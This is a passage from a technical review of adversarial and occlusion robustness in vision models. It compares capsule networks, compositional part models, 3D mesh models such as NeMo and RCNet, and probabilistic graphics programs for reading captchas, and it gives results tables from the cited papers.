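Michels, Uelwer and colleagues (2019), in *On the Vulnerability of Capsule Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, trained pairs of capsule and convolutional networks with almost equal accuracy on four datasets. They used the Carlini-Wagner and boundary attacks, DeepFool, and a universal attack. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear near the current image and steps towards the nearest decision boundary. The universal attack looks for a single perturbation that makes the network misclassify many images. The table gives the average L2 size of the perturbations, first for the convolutional network and then for the capsule network. Fashion-MNIST contains small greyscale pictures of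 clothes, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Data | Carlini-Wagner | Boundary | DeepFool | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.40 / 1.82 | 3.07 / 3.26 | 1.07 / 2.02 | 6.71 / 11.45 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.51 / 0.50 | 1.24 / 0.93 | 0.31 / 0.55 | 2.61 / 5.31 |
| SVHN | 0.67 / 0.60 | 2.42 / 1.88 | 0.41 / 0.80 | 2.46 / 8.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 1.38 / 0.72 | 0.23 / 0.16 | 2.45 / 2.70 |

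On MNIST, the capsule network was harder to fool than the convolutional network under every attack, but on CIFAR-10 it was easier to fool under three of the four. On the other two datasets, the result depends on the attack. On SVHN, for example, the capsule network looks about twice as robust under DeepFool but less robust under the boundary attack, which uses no gradients. DeepFool relies on a linear approximation that probably suits a network with routing poorly, so the larger perturbations it needs may reflect a weak attack rather than a robust network. Michels and colleagues conclude that capsule networks can be fooled as easily as convolutional ones, which is fair for CIFAR-10 but slightly overstated for MNIST.

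All four attacks were general-purpose. In *Effective and Efficient Vote Attack on Capsule Networks*, Gu, Wu and Tresp (2021) designed one specifically for capsules. They first examined how ordinary PGD affects the votes. On unaltered images, most votes for the right class point in roughly the same direction as that class's capsule. PGD changes the votes and their weights until the capsule is at right angles to most of its votes, which then contribute almost nothing. Meanwhile, the votes for a wrong class grow longer and their weights increase.

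To do this, PGD has to compute gradients through every round of routing, and Gu, Wu and Tresp suspected that the routing obscured them. Their vote attack leaves routing out. It takes the plain average of all N votes for each class, squashes it, and attacks the result:

score(j) = log ‖squash( (1/N) Σᵢ û(j|i) )‖

The attacker then gives the finished image to the complete network, including the routing, expecting that wrong votes will make the routing go wrong too.

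In the tests, a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, produced the primary capsules, and an ordinary ResNet-18 was the baseline. The table shows accuracy under PGD attacks with L-infinity limits of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN.

| Training and data | ResNet | Capsules, ordinary PGD | Capsules, vote attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 17.3% | 4.8% |
| Normal, SVHN | 0.1% | 34.8% | 8.1% |
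| Adversarial, CIFAR-10 | 43.9% | 45.5% | 43.7% |
| Adversarial, SVHN | 36.1% | 33.4% | 30.4% |

The normally trained capsule networks lost most of their apparent robustness. They still did better than the ResNet, but Gu, Wu and Tresp decline to call capsules more robust, because their capsule network had more parameters and they expect better attacks to lower its accuracy further. The rows for adversarial training matter more in practice, and they show no advantage for capsules. Adding the vote attack to the training raised accuracy under that attack slightly, to 44.1% on CIFAR-10 and 34.9% on SVHN, but did not put capsules clearly ahead.

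Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023) nevertheless concluded in favour of capsules in *RobCaps*. They tested the shallow 2017 design and DeepCaps, a deeper capsule network, against a convolutional network as deep as DeepCaps and against ResNet20, which is deeper but has fewer parameters. DeepCaps did better than the equally deep network on distorted images from all three datasets, and under PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs. The results against ResNet20 were mixed.

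| Test | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted MNIST digits (affNIST) | 87.6% | 96.4% |
| Distorted CIFAR-10 photographs | 78.7% | 75.8% |
| PGD on MNIST, limit 0.05 | 1.2% | 86.8% |
| PGD on traffic signs, limit 0.02 | 50.4% | 19.0% |
| PGD on CIFAR-10, limit 0.005 | 37.5% | 1.4% |

Here capsule networks do worse than the baseline on MNIST and better on CIFAR-10, the reverse of what Michels and colleagues found, so the kind of data cannot alone explain which network does better. The capsule networks also differ, since the term covers a three-layer model for digits, DeepCaps, and a ResNet with a layer of capsules on top. The choice of baseline matters too. ResNet20 uses average pooling, and its good score on affNIST fits the explanation that Gu, Tresp and Hu gave for the good score they found.

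The attacks explain some of the remaining disagreement. A limit of 0.005 is little more than 1 on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, where the usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8. The PGD attack also computed its gradients through the routing. Marchisio and colleagues stopped the Carlini-Wagner attack after at most ten steps on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. That attack has no fixed size limit, yet it fooled DeepCaps on only 86.8% of MNIST images, which suggests that it was stopped too early.

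Marchisio and colleagues do, however, agree with Gu, Tresp and Hu on routing. Replacing routing with a single pass left accuracy unchanged on distorted digits and raised it by about one percentage point on distorted CIFAR-10 photographs. On MNIST, the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the network less often without routing (74.0% of the time), but the network did slightly better with routing under PGD. They attribute the networks' advantage to how capsules learn features in layers. Their comparison with a convolutional network of equal depth partly supports this, but an attack that bypasses the routing might narrow the gap between those two networks as well.

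### Detecting an attack by redrawing the image

The decoder that capsule networks use in training can also serve as an alarm. Frosst, Sabour and Hinton (2018), in *DARCCC*, let the network classify an image, redraw it from the winning capsule, and measure the L2 distance between the two pictures. If an attacker has made the network see a "1" in a picture of a 6, the decoder tends to draw something like a 1, which is far from the 6. The detector flags an image x if

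‖r(v) − x‖ > θ,

where r(v) is the redrawn image and θ is set so that 5% of genuine images trigger a false alarm. Unlike ABS, this method picks the label before it redraws the image, which makes it much cheaper but leaves the classifier itself as easy to fool as before.

The idea also works with a convolutional network that has a decoder. *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (Qin, Frosst and colleagues, 2019) compares a capsule network with two such networks. In one, the decoder receives only the units that belong to the predicted class, as in a capsule network, while in the other it receives all the units. On MNIST, ordinary PGD fooled the capsule network on 99% of images, and the detector caught all of these errors. The Carlini-Wagner attack produced undetected errors on 19% of images for the capsule network, compared with 28% and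 63% for the two convolutional networks.

The detector was also sensitive to corruption. On digits obscured by artificial fog, the capsule network misread 84%, compared with 66% for each convolutional network, but it flagged practically all its mistakes. With lowered contrast, it misread 92% and again flagged the mistakes, while the convolutional networks had undetected errors on 33% and 49% of images. Capsules would therefore benefit a system that can refuse to answer, but would do worse in one that must always answer.

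Each group then attacked its own detector. In the stronger attack, by Qin and colleagues, the attacker alternates between changing the pixels to make the classification worse and changing them to bring the image closer to what the decoder produces for the new, wrong label. The table shows the share of images on which this attack, with any wrong label allowed, both fooled the network and escaped detection.

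| Data | Capsules | Convolutional, predicted class only | Convolutional, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

Capsules did best on all three datasets, but on house numbers the detector had almost stopped working.

Qin and colleagues argue that these figures are too harsh, because many of the altered images had come to look like the new class. If an image now shows a 0, "0" is the right answer and there is nothing to detect. When they attacked the capsule network on SVHN with "0" as the target and changes of up to 25/255, several images in a random sample of the successful attacks resembled zeros. This rarely happened with the convolutional networks. The capsule network was also much easier to fool into confusing similar classes than dissimilar ones, which is how a person might err. The argument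 is reasonable, but the evidence for it is a set of example images. Without human labels for the altered images, we can't tell how much of the 97.5% it explains.

Gu, Wu and Tresp combined the vote attack with the two-step attack on Fashion-MNIST. This raised undetected errors on the capsule network from 78.2% to 86.1%, above the 81.2% they measured for the convolutional network that redraws from the predicted class. The altered images looked the same as those from the ordinary attack, so the additional undetected errors don't seem to come from making one garment look like another.

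Even without an attacker, the method has trouble with ordinary photographs. Like ABS, it measures similarity by L2 distance. It also reconstructs the whole image from one object's capsule, which Qin and colleagues acknowledge makes little sense for ImageNet, where the labelled object appears with a background and other objects.

### The problem of larger images

Sabour and colleagues had already run into the background problem in 2017. They needed to average seven models to reach 10.6% error on CIFAR-10. They explained that capsules, like generative models, tend to model everything in an image, and that the backgrounds in CIFAR-10 vary too much for a network of reasonable size to do this. Later designs such as DeepCaps reach a respectable error of about 8% on CIFAR-10, but its photographs are only 32 pixels wide.

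Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, report that despite major efforts nobody had scaled the 2017 design to more realistically sized datasets, and they argue that doing so is most likely impossible. Routing is supposed to form a parse tree for each image by attaching every part to its whole, but they show that the trained networks contain no such tree. If they are right, these capsule networks do not learn the compositional structure they were designed to learn, and their failures under attack are little evidence about models that do represent parts.

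Later research on routing supports this. *The Convergence of Dynamic Routing between Capsules* (2025) finds in preliminary experiments that changing the routing algorithm mostly leaves the classification unchanged. Repeating the routing just drives the weights towards all or nothing, as happened to the two strokes that voted for "7".

Recent papers still claim that capsule networks are robust. *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction* (2025) describes them as inherently robust to adversarial attacks, citing Marchisio and colleagues among others, but acknowledges that earlier capsule networks struggled with background and texture. *MSPCaps* (2025), which combines capsules from several image scales, reports that its large version stays accurate on CIFAR-10 as attacks grow stronger. The attacks were FGSM and ten steps of BIM, the same two methods Hinton and colleagues used in 2018, and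 the small version was less accurate than the original capsule network once the perturbation limit exceeded 0.01. A convincing test would at least include the vote attack, adapted to the new routing, and a gradient-free attack.

Capsules are also still used for reasons unrelated to attacks. *Multiple Additive Neural Networks for Structured and Unstructured Data* (2026) uses them as building blocks in an image classifier that adds up many small networks, on the grounds that they work especially well with few training images.

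## Models of object parts and 3D shape

Capsule networks have to learn parts and poses while they learn to output labels. Adam Kortylewski, Alan Yuille and their collaborators have taken a more direct approach, developing a series of models with the arrangement of an object's parts built in. These models are both compositional and generative, but they generate the internal features of an ordinary network instead of pixels.

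Features suit this purpose because they are less sensitive to unimportant differences. A model that generates pixels needs a separate image for every colour and variant of a car. Late-layer features change much less when the paint or the exact shape of the bonnet changes. However, the attacks on GBZ showed that an attacker may be able to change the features with a tiny change to the pixels.

In 2017, George and colleagues introduced an earlier part-based model, the Recursive Cortical Network, and used it to solve captchas, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. Kortylewski and colleagues cite it among the compositional models that can classify partly covered two-dimensional patterns. Photographs of solid objects are harder to classify because the arrangement of the parts changes with the viewpoint.

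### Part templates and a switch for occlusion

Compositional convolutional networks keep the convolutional layers of a standard network such as VGG16 and replace its final layers with a model of parts. The convolutional layers output a grid of feature vectors, one for each position in the image. Kortylewski and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 and cluster the vectors from the training images. The centre of each cluster works as a part detector. One detector responds to the tops of bicycle wheels, for example, and another to the sides of school buses, although nobody labelled these parts.

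The likelihood of a feature vector f under part k is

p(f|k) = exp(30 μ(k) · f) / Z,

where μ(k) is the centre of the cluster, the dot product measures how similar f is to it, and Z is a constant. A template for each class lists how common every part is at every position. Writing α(i,k,y) for the share of part k at position i in class y, the likelihood of the feature vector at that position is

p(f(i)|y) = Σₖ α(i,k,y) p(f(i)|k).

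Multiplying these likelihoods over all positions gives the likelihood of the whole grid. The template for a car seen from the side, for example, makes wheels likely at the bottom left and bottom right. Each class has four templates, and the model uses whichever fits best. For cars, buses and bicycles, the four templates came to represent different viewing directions, even though the model was trained without pose labels.

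Multiplication makes such a model fragile when something covers the object, because a few very unlikely positions can outweigh all the others. Kortylewski and colleagues therefore add an outlier model, which offers a second explanation for every position. It consists of five "occluder" models, learned from photographs that contain none of the target objects, and it describes features that might turn up anywhere. At each position the score uses the better of the two explanations:

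score(y) = Σᵢ max( log p(f(i)|y), log p(f(i)|occluder) ).

Each of the two terms also includes a fixed prior probability that the position is visible or covered.

Suppose the grid has ten positions and the image shows a bus with a tree in front of four of them. The log-likelihoods, including the priors, might be:

| Position | Bus template | Car template | Occluder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the 6 visible positions | −1 | −3 | −4 |
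| Each of the 4 covered positions | −12 | −5 | −4 |

Without the switch, the bus scores 6 × (−1) + 4 × (−12) = −54 and the car scores 6 × (−3) + 4 × (−5) = −38, so the model outputs "car". With the switch, every covered position counts as −4 for both classes. The bus then scores −22 and the car −34, and the bus's lead of 12 comes entirely from its visible part.

The switch limits how much a covered position can lower the right class's score, in this example to 3 points, however little the tree resembles a bus. But a covered position can still favor a wrong class. If the object in front of the bus looked like car parts in the right places, each covered position would score −1 for the car and −4 for the bus, and four such positions would exactly cancel the bus's lead. A tree is unlikely to match a car this way, but an attacker could design a patch that does.

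### Accuracy on partly covered objects

To test the idea, Kortylewski and colleagues trained their models on photographs of unobstructed vehicles from PASCAL3D+, a collection with 3D annotations. They then pasted other objects over the vehicles in the test images. The table shows the percentage of vehicles each model classified correctly when the pasted items were natural objects, such as animals. ResNeXt is a variant of ResNet.

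| Model | Nothing covered | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered | 60–80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 99.2 | 93.8 | 79.6 | 62.2 |
| ResNeXt | 99.7 | 94.5 | 76.7 | 55.9 |
| Part model on two layers of VGG16 | 99.3 | 97.9 | 94.6 | 88.4 |
| Part model on ResNeXt | 99.7 | 98.0 | 93.0 | 83.3 |

With the heaviest occlusion, a part model on an earlier layer of VGG16 reached 88.1%, while one on the last convolutional layer reached 72.8%. Kortylewski and colleagues suggest that the irregular outlines of natural objects disturb the higher layers more. The switch works best when occlusion alters features in only one place, but a feature in a late layer depends on a wide area of the image, so an object in front of a car door can also alter the features of the wheel next to it.

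Kortylewski and colleagues tested the effect of generative training separately from that of the part-based architecture. The usual training combines a classification loss with two terms that reward a high likelihood, one for the part detectors and one for the templates. When they removed both likelihood terms from the ResNeXt version, its average accuracy over all levels and types of occlusion fell from 94.1% to 84.4%, close to the 83.4% of plain ResNeXt. The model still had its detectors, templates and switch, but they gave little benefit when it was trained only to output the right label. Restoring only the template term raised accuracy to 90.1%, and restoring only the detector term raised it to 93.0%. Because the model's architecture stayed the same throughout, this is unusually direct evidence that generative training itself improves robustness to occlusion.

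Ordinary networks can nearly match part models on occluded objects if they are trained on images with occlusion. Kortylewski and colleagues also used photographs from MS-COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes, in which real objects block the view of some vehicles. After training on unoccluded MS-COCO vehicles, ResNeXt correctly classified 73.9% of the most heavily occluded vehicles and the part model 91.8%. When the training images also included pasted occluders, ResNeXt rose to 89.0% and the part model stayed at 91.8%, a difference of two photographs out of 73. Averaged over the four levels of occlusion, ResNeXt then scored 94.1% and the part model 95.0%.

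The part model's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't need examples of occlusion. A version trained only on uncovered PASCAL3D+ vehicles averaged 93.5% on the MS-COCO photographs, almost as high as the ResNeXt trained on pasted occluders. Not needing examples is useful when the occluders can't be predicted, but for these vehicles, training the ResNeXt on simulated occlusion worked about as well.

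The advantage is smaller with more varied objects. On 100 ImageNet classes, a part model correctly classified 16.0% of the most heavily covered objects, compared with 10.5% for a ResNeXt trained on images with random squares masked out. On uncovered objects, the part model was less accurate, at 94.2% against 97.1%.

### Finding the object and ignoring its surroundings

All these tests used images already cropped around the object. The templates depend on this cropping because they specify where each part should be. When Kortylewski and colleagues used a standard network to propose boxes around possible vehicles, the part model's detection score on uncovered vehicles was 74.2%, compared with 98.0% for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector. The proposed boxes were often not centred on the vehicle. Combining the parts' estimates of where the centre and corners should be raised the score to 91.7%.

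An object's surroundings can also mislead a detector. Aeroplanes usually appear against the sky, so a template learned from whole crops includes some sky. If most of the aeroplane is hidden, the sky may become the strongest remaining evidence, and the detector may report an aeroplane where there is none. Kortylewski and colleagues therefore modelled the object and its surroundings separately and combined the two with adjustable weights. On the most heavily covered MS-COCO vehicles, cutting the weight of the surroundings from a half to a fifth raised the detection score from 40.4% to 59.6%. Ignoring the surroundings altogether gave 54.4%, so they still contain useful information. A Faster R-CNN trained with pasted occluders scored 45.6%.

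### Fitting a 3D mesh to a photograph

Four flat templates represent a solid object only crudely. *NeMo* (Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille, 2021) replaces them with a single 3D mesh, a surface made of points joined into flat faces. NeMo stores a feature vector at each point, where a graphics program would store a colour. It learns these vectors from photographs in which the object's pose is known, since the pose determines where each visible point appears in the image. A contrastive loss trains the feature network to give different points different features, so that the features of a car's front wheel differ from those of its back wheel and the background.

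NeMo then estimates the pose of an object in a new photograph by render-and-compare, a form of analysis by synthesis:

1. Run the network on the photograph to obtain its grid of features.
2. Render the mesh from 144 starting viewpoints (12 directions around the object, 4 heights and 3 tilts of the camera), which produces a grid of features for each viewpoint.
3. Compare the rendered grids with the photograph's grid and keep the closest match.
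4. Use gradient descent to adjust the three viewing angles until the match stops improving.

If covered and visible positions are equally likely in advance, and all features vary by the same amount, the quantity to minimise is

L(pose) = Σ min( ‖f(i) − θ(r)‖², ‖f(i) − β‖² ) + Σ ‖f(i) − β‖².

The first sum covers the positions inside the outline of the rendered mesh, and the second covers the rest of the image. θ(r) is the vector stored at the surface point r that the pose places at position i, and β is a typical background feature. The minimum in the first sum serves the same purpose as the switch in the part model. If a lamp post hides the car door, each hidden position adds no more to the sum than the distance between its feature and β.

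Step 4 works because the mismatch between features changes smoothly as the mesh turns, whereas a search that compares pixels tends to get stuck at poor solutions. The result still depends on the starting viewpoint. NeMo's estimate was within 30 degrees of the true pose for 86.7% of uncovered objects with 144 starting viewpoints to choose from, 80.4% with six and 54.9% with one. The procedure takes about eight seconds per image.

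This task is narrower than recognition, because NeMo receives the category, centre and size of the object in advance. Wang and colleagues compared NeMo with networks including a ResNet-50 that chooses among ranges of angles, and StarMap, which first locates distinctive points on the object. All the models learned from the same training data. The table shows the percentage of estimates within 30 and 10 degrees of the true pose.

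| Model | Nothing covered | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered | 60–80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 87.6 / 43.9 | 73.2 / 28.1 | 58.4 / 18.6 | 43.1 / 9.9 |
| StarMap | 89.4 / 59.5 | 71.1 / 34.4 | 47.2 / 13.9 | 22.9 / 3.7 |
| NeMo with detailed meshes | 84.1 / 60.4 | 73.1 / 45.1 | 59.9 / 30.2 | 41.3 / 14.5 |
| NeMo with plain boxes | 86.7 / 63.2 | 77.2 / 49.9 | 65.2 / 34.5 | 47.1 / 17.8 |

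NeMo has a clear lead at 10 degrees but only a small one at 30 degrees, where the version with detailed meshes falls slightly behind ResNet-50 under the heaviest occlusion. The version in the last row replaces the detailed mesh with a box that tightly encloses the object, and the results improve, so accurate 3D shapes do not explain NeMo's results. Wang and colleagues think that simplifying the detailed meshes may have removed important parts.

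The features affect accuracy more than the switch does. Under the heaviest occlusion, removing the switch lowered the box version's accuracy at 30 degrees from 47.1% to 44.4%. Replacing the contrastively trained features with those from a standard ImageNet network lowered it to 26.9%, and lowered accuracy on uncovered objects to 69.7%.

The mesh helps most with new viewpoints. Wang and colleagues trained the models only on front and rear views and tested them on side views. For cars, the box version was within 10 degrees on 85.4% of side views, compared with 34.2% for StarMap and 11.7% for ResNet-50. A mesh can be rotated to a new view without any training examples of that view. The test puts ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, though, because some of the angle ranges it had to choose from never occurred in its training data. Cars were also NeMo's best category on ordinary images.

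### Recognising objects by comparing meshes

Render-and-compare can also classify an object by fitting each category's mesh and choosing the one with the smallest mismatch. NeMo cannot do this directly because it trains a separate feature network for each category, so mismatches are not comparable across categories. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) includes as an appendix a paper by Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues on RCNet, which uses one feature network for all categories. RCNet uses the same kind of mesh for every category, a box with about 1,100 points. It is partly discriminative, because its training also pushes the average surface features of different categories apart.

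Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues compared RCNet with four standard networks: ResNet-50, the more recent convolutional network ConvNeXt, and two vision transformers. The table shows classification accuracy on PASCAL3D+ images with pasted objects and on photographs from the first version of the OOD-CV benchmark, each unusual in one respect.

| Test images | ResNet-50 | Best standard network | RCNet |
|---|---|---|---|
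| Nothing covered | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.1 |
| 20–40% covered | 93.8 | 95.3 | 96.1 |
| 40–60% covered | 77.8 | 81.3 | 86.8 |
| 60–80% covered | 45.2 | 50.9 | 59.1 |
| Unusual shape | 55.2 | 65.9 | 84.6 |
| Unusual pose | 61.2 | 71.4 | 88.2 |
| Unusual texture | 48.3 | 61.4 | 90.3 |
| Unusual context | 45.1 | 63.0 | 85.2 |
| Unusual weather | 47.3 | 59.6 | 82.4 |

RCNet also had the highest average over 12 artificial corruptions, at 90.2%, compared with 87.6% for the better vision transformer and 78.7% for ResNet-50. This average excludes random noise because the preprocessing in some of the standard networks reduces it. ResNet-50 did better than RCNet on snow and zoom blur.

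RCNet needs a 3D pose label for every training image. Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues gave every standard network a second output for pose, so that it could learn from the same labels. They also trained the standard networks on shifted, rotated, rescaled and flipped copies of the images, which RCNet did not get. Neither extra labels nor extra images therefore explain RCNet's gain. RCNet does use the labels in more detail, because it learns which point of the surface produced each feature, while a standard network learns three angles from each photograph.

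They also tried to separate the effect of the features from that of the mesh by putting ordinary output layers on top of RCNet's trained features. The share of uncovered objects given both the right class and a pose within 10 degrees fell from 61.5% to 45.6%. On covered objects it fell from 26.6% to 15.9%. The mesh clearly helps with this combined task. But RCNet scored 61.6% for pose alone on uncovered objects, so nearly all its failures there involved pose errors, and the experiment does not show how much the mesh helps in choosing the right class.

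A related model does much less well at classification. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Textured Deformable Meshes for Robust Analysis-by-Synthesis*, start with a sphere and use a small network to deform it into the shapes of a category, which it learns from about four to ten computer models per category. The search then adjusts shape and size as well as pose. This helps in tracing an object's full outline, including the hidden part. Under the heaviest occlusion, the overlap between the traced and the true outline was 57.5%, compared with 47.3% for a standard network trained on several tasks. Classification was mostly less accurate than with ResNet-50:

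| Model | Nothing covered | 20–40% covered | 40–60% covered | 60–80% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.7 | 91.6 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
| Deformable meshes | 94.1 | 85.0 | 67.8 | 43.2 |

One possible reason is that a flexible mesh of the wrong category can stretch to fit the object. Analysis by synthesis on digits has the same problem when the decoder for 3s is powerful enough to draw an 8. This is less likely with RCNet's rigid boxes. The two models also learn their features differently, so flexibility may not fully explain the result. Whatever the reason, comparing 3D reconstructions does not guarantee robust classification.

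### Changing one property at a time

The OOD-CV-v2 benchmark can show which natural changes a 3D model helps with. For ten kinds of object, Zhao and colleagues collected photographs that differ from the training images in shape, pose, texture, context or weather, and discarded any that differed in more than one way. They found some with searches such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". To test occlusion, they pasted animals, plants and people over ordinary photographs. The table shows how often ResNet-50 names the object correctly, and how often ResNet-50 and NeMo estimate its pose to within 30 degrees.

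| Test images | Classification, ResNet-50 | Pose, ResNet-50 | Pose, NeMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training images | 83.9 | 62.4 | 66.7 |
| Unusual shape | 68.7 | 43.5 | 51.7 |
| Unusual pose | 76.1 | 45.2 | 56.9 |
| Unusual texture | 67.6 | 51.4 | 52.6 |
| Unusual context | 65.1 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| Unusual weather | 71.5 | 49.5 | 49.8 |
| Pasted occluders | 58.5 | 41.6 | 50.8 or 62.2 |

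Zhao and colleagues give two different figures for NeMo under occlusion, both well above ResNet-50's. NeMo also has a clear lead on unusual shapes and poses. It is 4.3 points ahead on ordinary images but at most 1.2 points ahead when texture, context or weather changes, so these changes reduce its accuracy more than ResNet-50's.

Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of images to the training set, has nearly the opposite strengths to NeMo. AugMix, which blends several distorted copies of an image, raised ResNet-50's pose accuracy in unusual weather from 49.5% to 55.6% but left it almost unchanged for unusual shapes and poses. Adding AugMix to NeMo raised its accuracy in unusual weather from 49.8% to 56.7% and preserved its advantage on shape and pose.

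This division between geometry and appearance does not hold in every comparison. Wang and colleagues tested NeMo and ResNet-50 on the first version of the benchmark while evaluating their deformable meshes. At 30 degrees, NeMo scored 49.6% on unusual shapes and 35.5% on unusual poses, while ResNet-50 scored 50.5% and 34.5%. Averaged over the five changes, NeMo scored 48.1%, the deformable meshes 50.0% and ResNet-50 51.8%. At 10 degrees, both mesh models outperformed ResNet-50, with 23.6% for the deformable meshes and 21.7% for NeMo against 18.1%. Across these studies, the mesh models' advantage is most consistent when the task requires a precise pose.

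RCNet's lead in classification also depends on the baseline. In the comparison by Jesslen, Zhang and colleagues, ResNet-50 scored between 45% and 61% on the five natural changes, and RCNet scored 27 to 42 points higher. Zhao and colleagues' own ResNet-50 scored between 65% and 76% on the corresponding parts of the larger second version, which is still 11 to 23 points below RCNet's scores. The test images differ, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that a weak baseline accounts for part of the original gap.

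Images with several changes at once are much harder to classify. An unusual pose lowered ResNet-50's accuracy from 83.9% to 76.1%, and an unusual context lowered it to 65.1%. With both changes, accuracy fell to 43.5%, below the 57.3% expected if the two losses added up. Compositional models should be best at handling new combinations of familiar elements. But Zhao and colleagues tested combinations only on ordinary networks, so it is unknown whether NeMo or RCNet would lose less accuracy.

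### Attacks on part and mesh models

A patch attack resembles occlusion, so the switch should offer some protection. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, tested this on PASCAL3D+ and German traffic signs, using attacks that also search for the most damaging place to put the patch. Adversarial training gave standard networks only limited protection. The compositional networks were far more robust, even without adversarial training. However, they struggled to distinguish traffic signs that differ only in small details, perhaps because their part detectors group similar-looking patches together.

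These were black-box attacks, so the results do not cover a white-box attacker who designs the patch around the switch. Such an attacker would do better to imitate the parts of a car where the car template expects them, as in the example with ten positions. The switch limits the damage from making the covered region look as unlike a bus as possible. The attacker could also use the patch to alter features outside its borders, because late features depend on a wide area.

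When a small perturbation is spread over the whole image, the switch cannot isolate the damage to a few positions. The model is probably vulnerable to feature matching, the attack that defeated the VGG-based version of GBZ. If an attacker can give a bus the features of a car at every position, the car templates will fit best and nothing will look covered. The generative training that helped so much against occlusion acts on the model of the features, and Kortylewski and colleagues left the convolutional layers below it unchanged.

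Mesh models are vulnerable in the same way. The experiments on NeMo, RCNet and deformable meshes test robustness to occlusion and natural changes, and RCNet's also test corruptions, but none include an adversarial attack. A white-box attacker could render the mesh of a wrong category in a plausible pose and adjust the photograph's pixels until its features match the rendered ones, without computing gradients through the whole search over poses. The vote attack on capsule networks bypasses the routing in a similar way. Contrastive training might make the features harder to match, but it does not include adversarial examples, so there is no particular reason to expect it to stop a determined attacker.

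The faster version of RCNet is also vulnerable because it doesn't always use meshes to choose a label. Fitting a mesh for every category is slow, so this version first runs an ordinary output layer. If that layer is at least 95% confident, RCNet accepts its label and uses the mesh only to refine the pose. Otherwise it fits meshes for the three likeliest categories, and it runs a full search if none of them fits well. This cut computation to 12% of the original on uncovered objects and 75% on covered ones, with almost no loss of accuracy. But an attacker who can make the ordinary layer at least 95% confident in a wrong label doesn't need to fool the mesh models, and PGD tends to produce this kind of overconfident error.

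Attackers can also change the object instead of the photograph. MeshAdv, an attack on ordinary networks, alters the shape or texture of a 3D object so that the networks misclassify pictures of it. Limits on pixel changes do not describe such an attack well, because a slight dent in a surface can change many pixels. The mesh models NeMo and RCNet have no accurate surface against which to check for a distorted shape, because they use plain boxes and are trained to learn features that do not depend on details of shape.

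## Vision as a probabilistic program

The mesh models compare a rendered object with neural network features, which an attacker may be able to control. A probabilistic graphics program can instead compare its rendering directly with what the camera recorded. It can also build scenes from several objects and represent how they rest on one another.

A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices. A probabilistic graphics program uses these choices to generate a scene, then renders it and adds noise. To interpret a real image, an inference procedure searches for choices that could plausibly have produced it. This is analysis by synthesis, as in ABS, but here a programmer writes most of the model by hand.

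### Reading distorted letters

Mansinghka, Kulkarni and colleagues (2013), in *Approximate Bayesian Image Interpretation using Generative Probabilistic Graphics Programs*, set out the general form of these programs and wrote one that reads captchas. It has fewer than 20 lines of probabilistic code, which do the following:

1. For each of ten possible characters, toss a coin to decide whether it is present.
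2. Choose at random which of 36 letters and digits it is, where it goes, how big it is and how far it tilts, up to 20 degrees either way.
3. Choose how much to blur each character and the picture as a whole.
4. Draw the picture with ordinary graphics software.
5. Score it against the real captcha, pixel by pixel, allowing for Gaussian noise whose strength is another random choice.

Write S for the characters, X for the blur and noise settings, and f(S, X) for the rendered picture. The probability of an interpretation, given the captcha I, is then

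p(S, X | I) ∝ p(S) p(X) p(I | f(S, X), X).

There are far too many interpretations to check them all, so the program uses Metropolis-Hastings, a standard method for drawing samples from a complicated distribution. Each step picks one variable, such as the identity of the third character, draws a new value from its prior distribution and renders the picture again. The procedure keeps the new value with probability

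min(1, p(I | new picture) / p(I | old picture)).

The prior does not appear in this ratio because the proposed values are already drawn from it. Suppose the captcha shows an 8 and the current guess is B. Changing B to 8 raises the likelihood, so the procedure always accepts the change. Changing B to Q might lower the log-likelihood by 3, and the procedure accepts such a change with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. Occasionally accepting a worse guess helps the search leave a poor interpretation.

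If a sharply drawn letter is misplaced both horizontally and vertically, correcting one coordinate may not make it overlap the real letter, so the match does not improve. A blurred letter covers more of the picture, so it can overlap the real letter sooner. In a representative run, new letters often started out blurred and became sharper once the search had found their position and identity. When Mansinghka and colleagues made the program render everything sharply, its runs got stuck in wrong interpretations.

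On more than 40 captchas, the program identified 70.6% of the characters. Tesseract, a widely used system for reading printed text, identified 37.7%, but it was not built for captchas. Some of the captchas had broken strokes or warped letters, which the program does not model, so it tolerated a moderately wrong model. Captchas are adversarial only in a loose sense, because they were designed to defeat software in general and were not optimised against this program.

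A second program located roads in 80 frames from KITTI, a collection of driving scenes. It distinguished lane from non-lane with 74.6% accuracy, compared with 68.3% for an engineered lane detector. It used colour models from ten training images; with the best single model, its accuracy was 64.6%. On a frame with an intersection, which the program cannot represent, its samples varied widely, revealing uncertainty that a single answer would have hidden.

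*Picture* (Kulkarni, Kohli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a programming language for generative vision models, with preliminary results on faces, bodies and objects. The paper said that few people used generative vision because each model needed a lot of engineering and the search was slow.

### Locating objects on a table

*3DP3* (Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to a robotics problem, estimating each object's position and orientation from a camera's colour and depth images. The system receives the number of objects and their types in advance.

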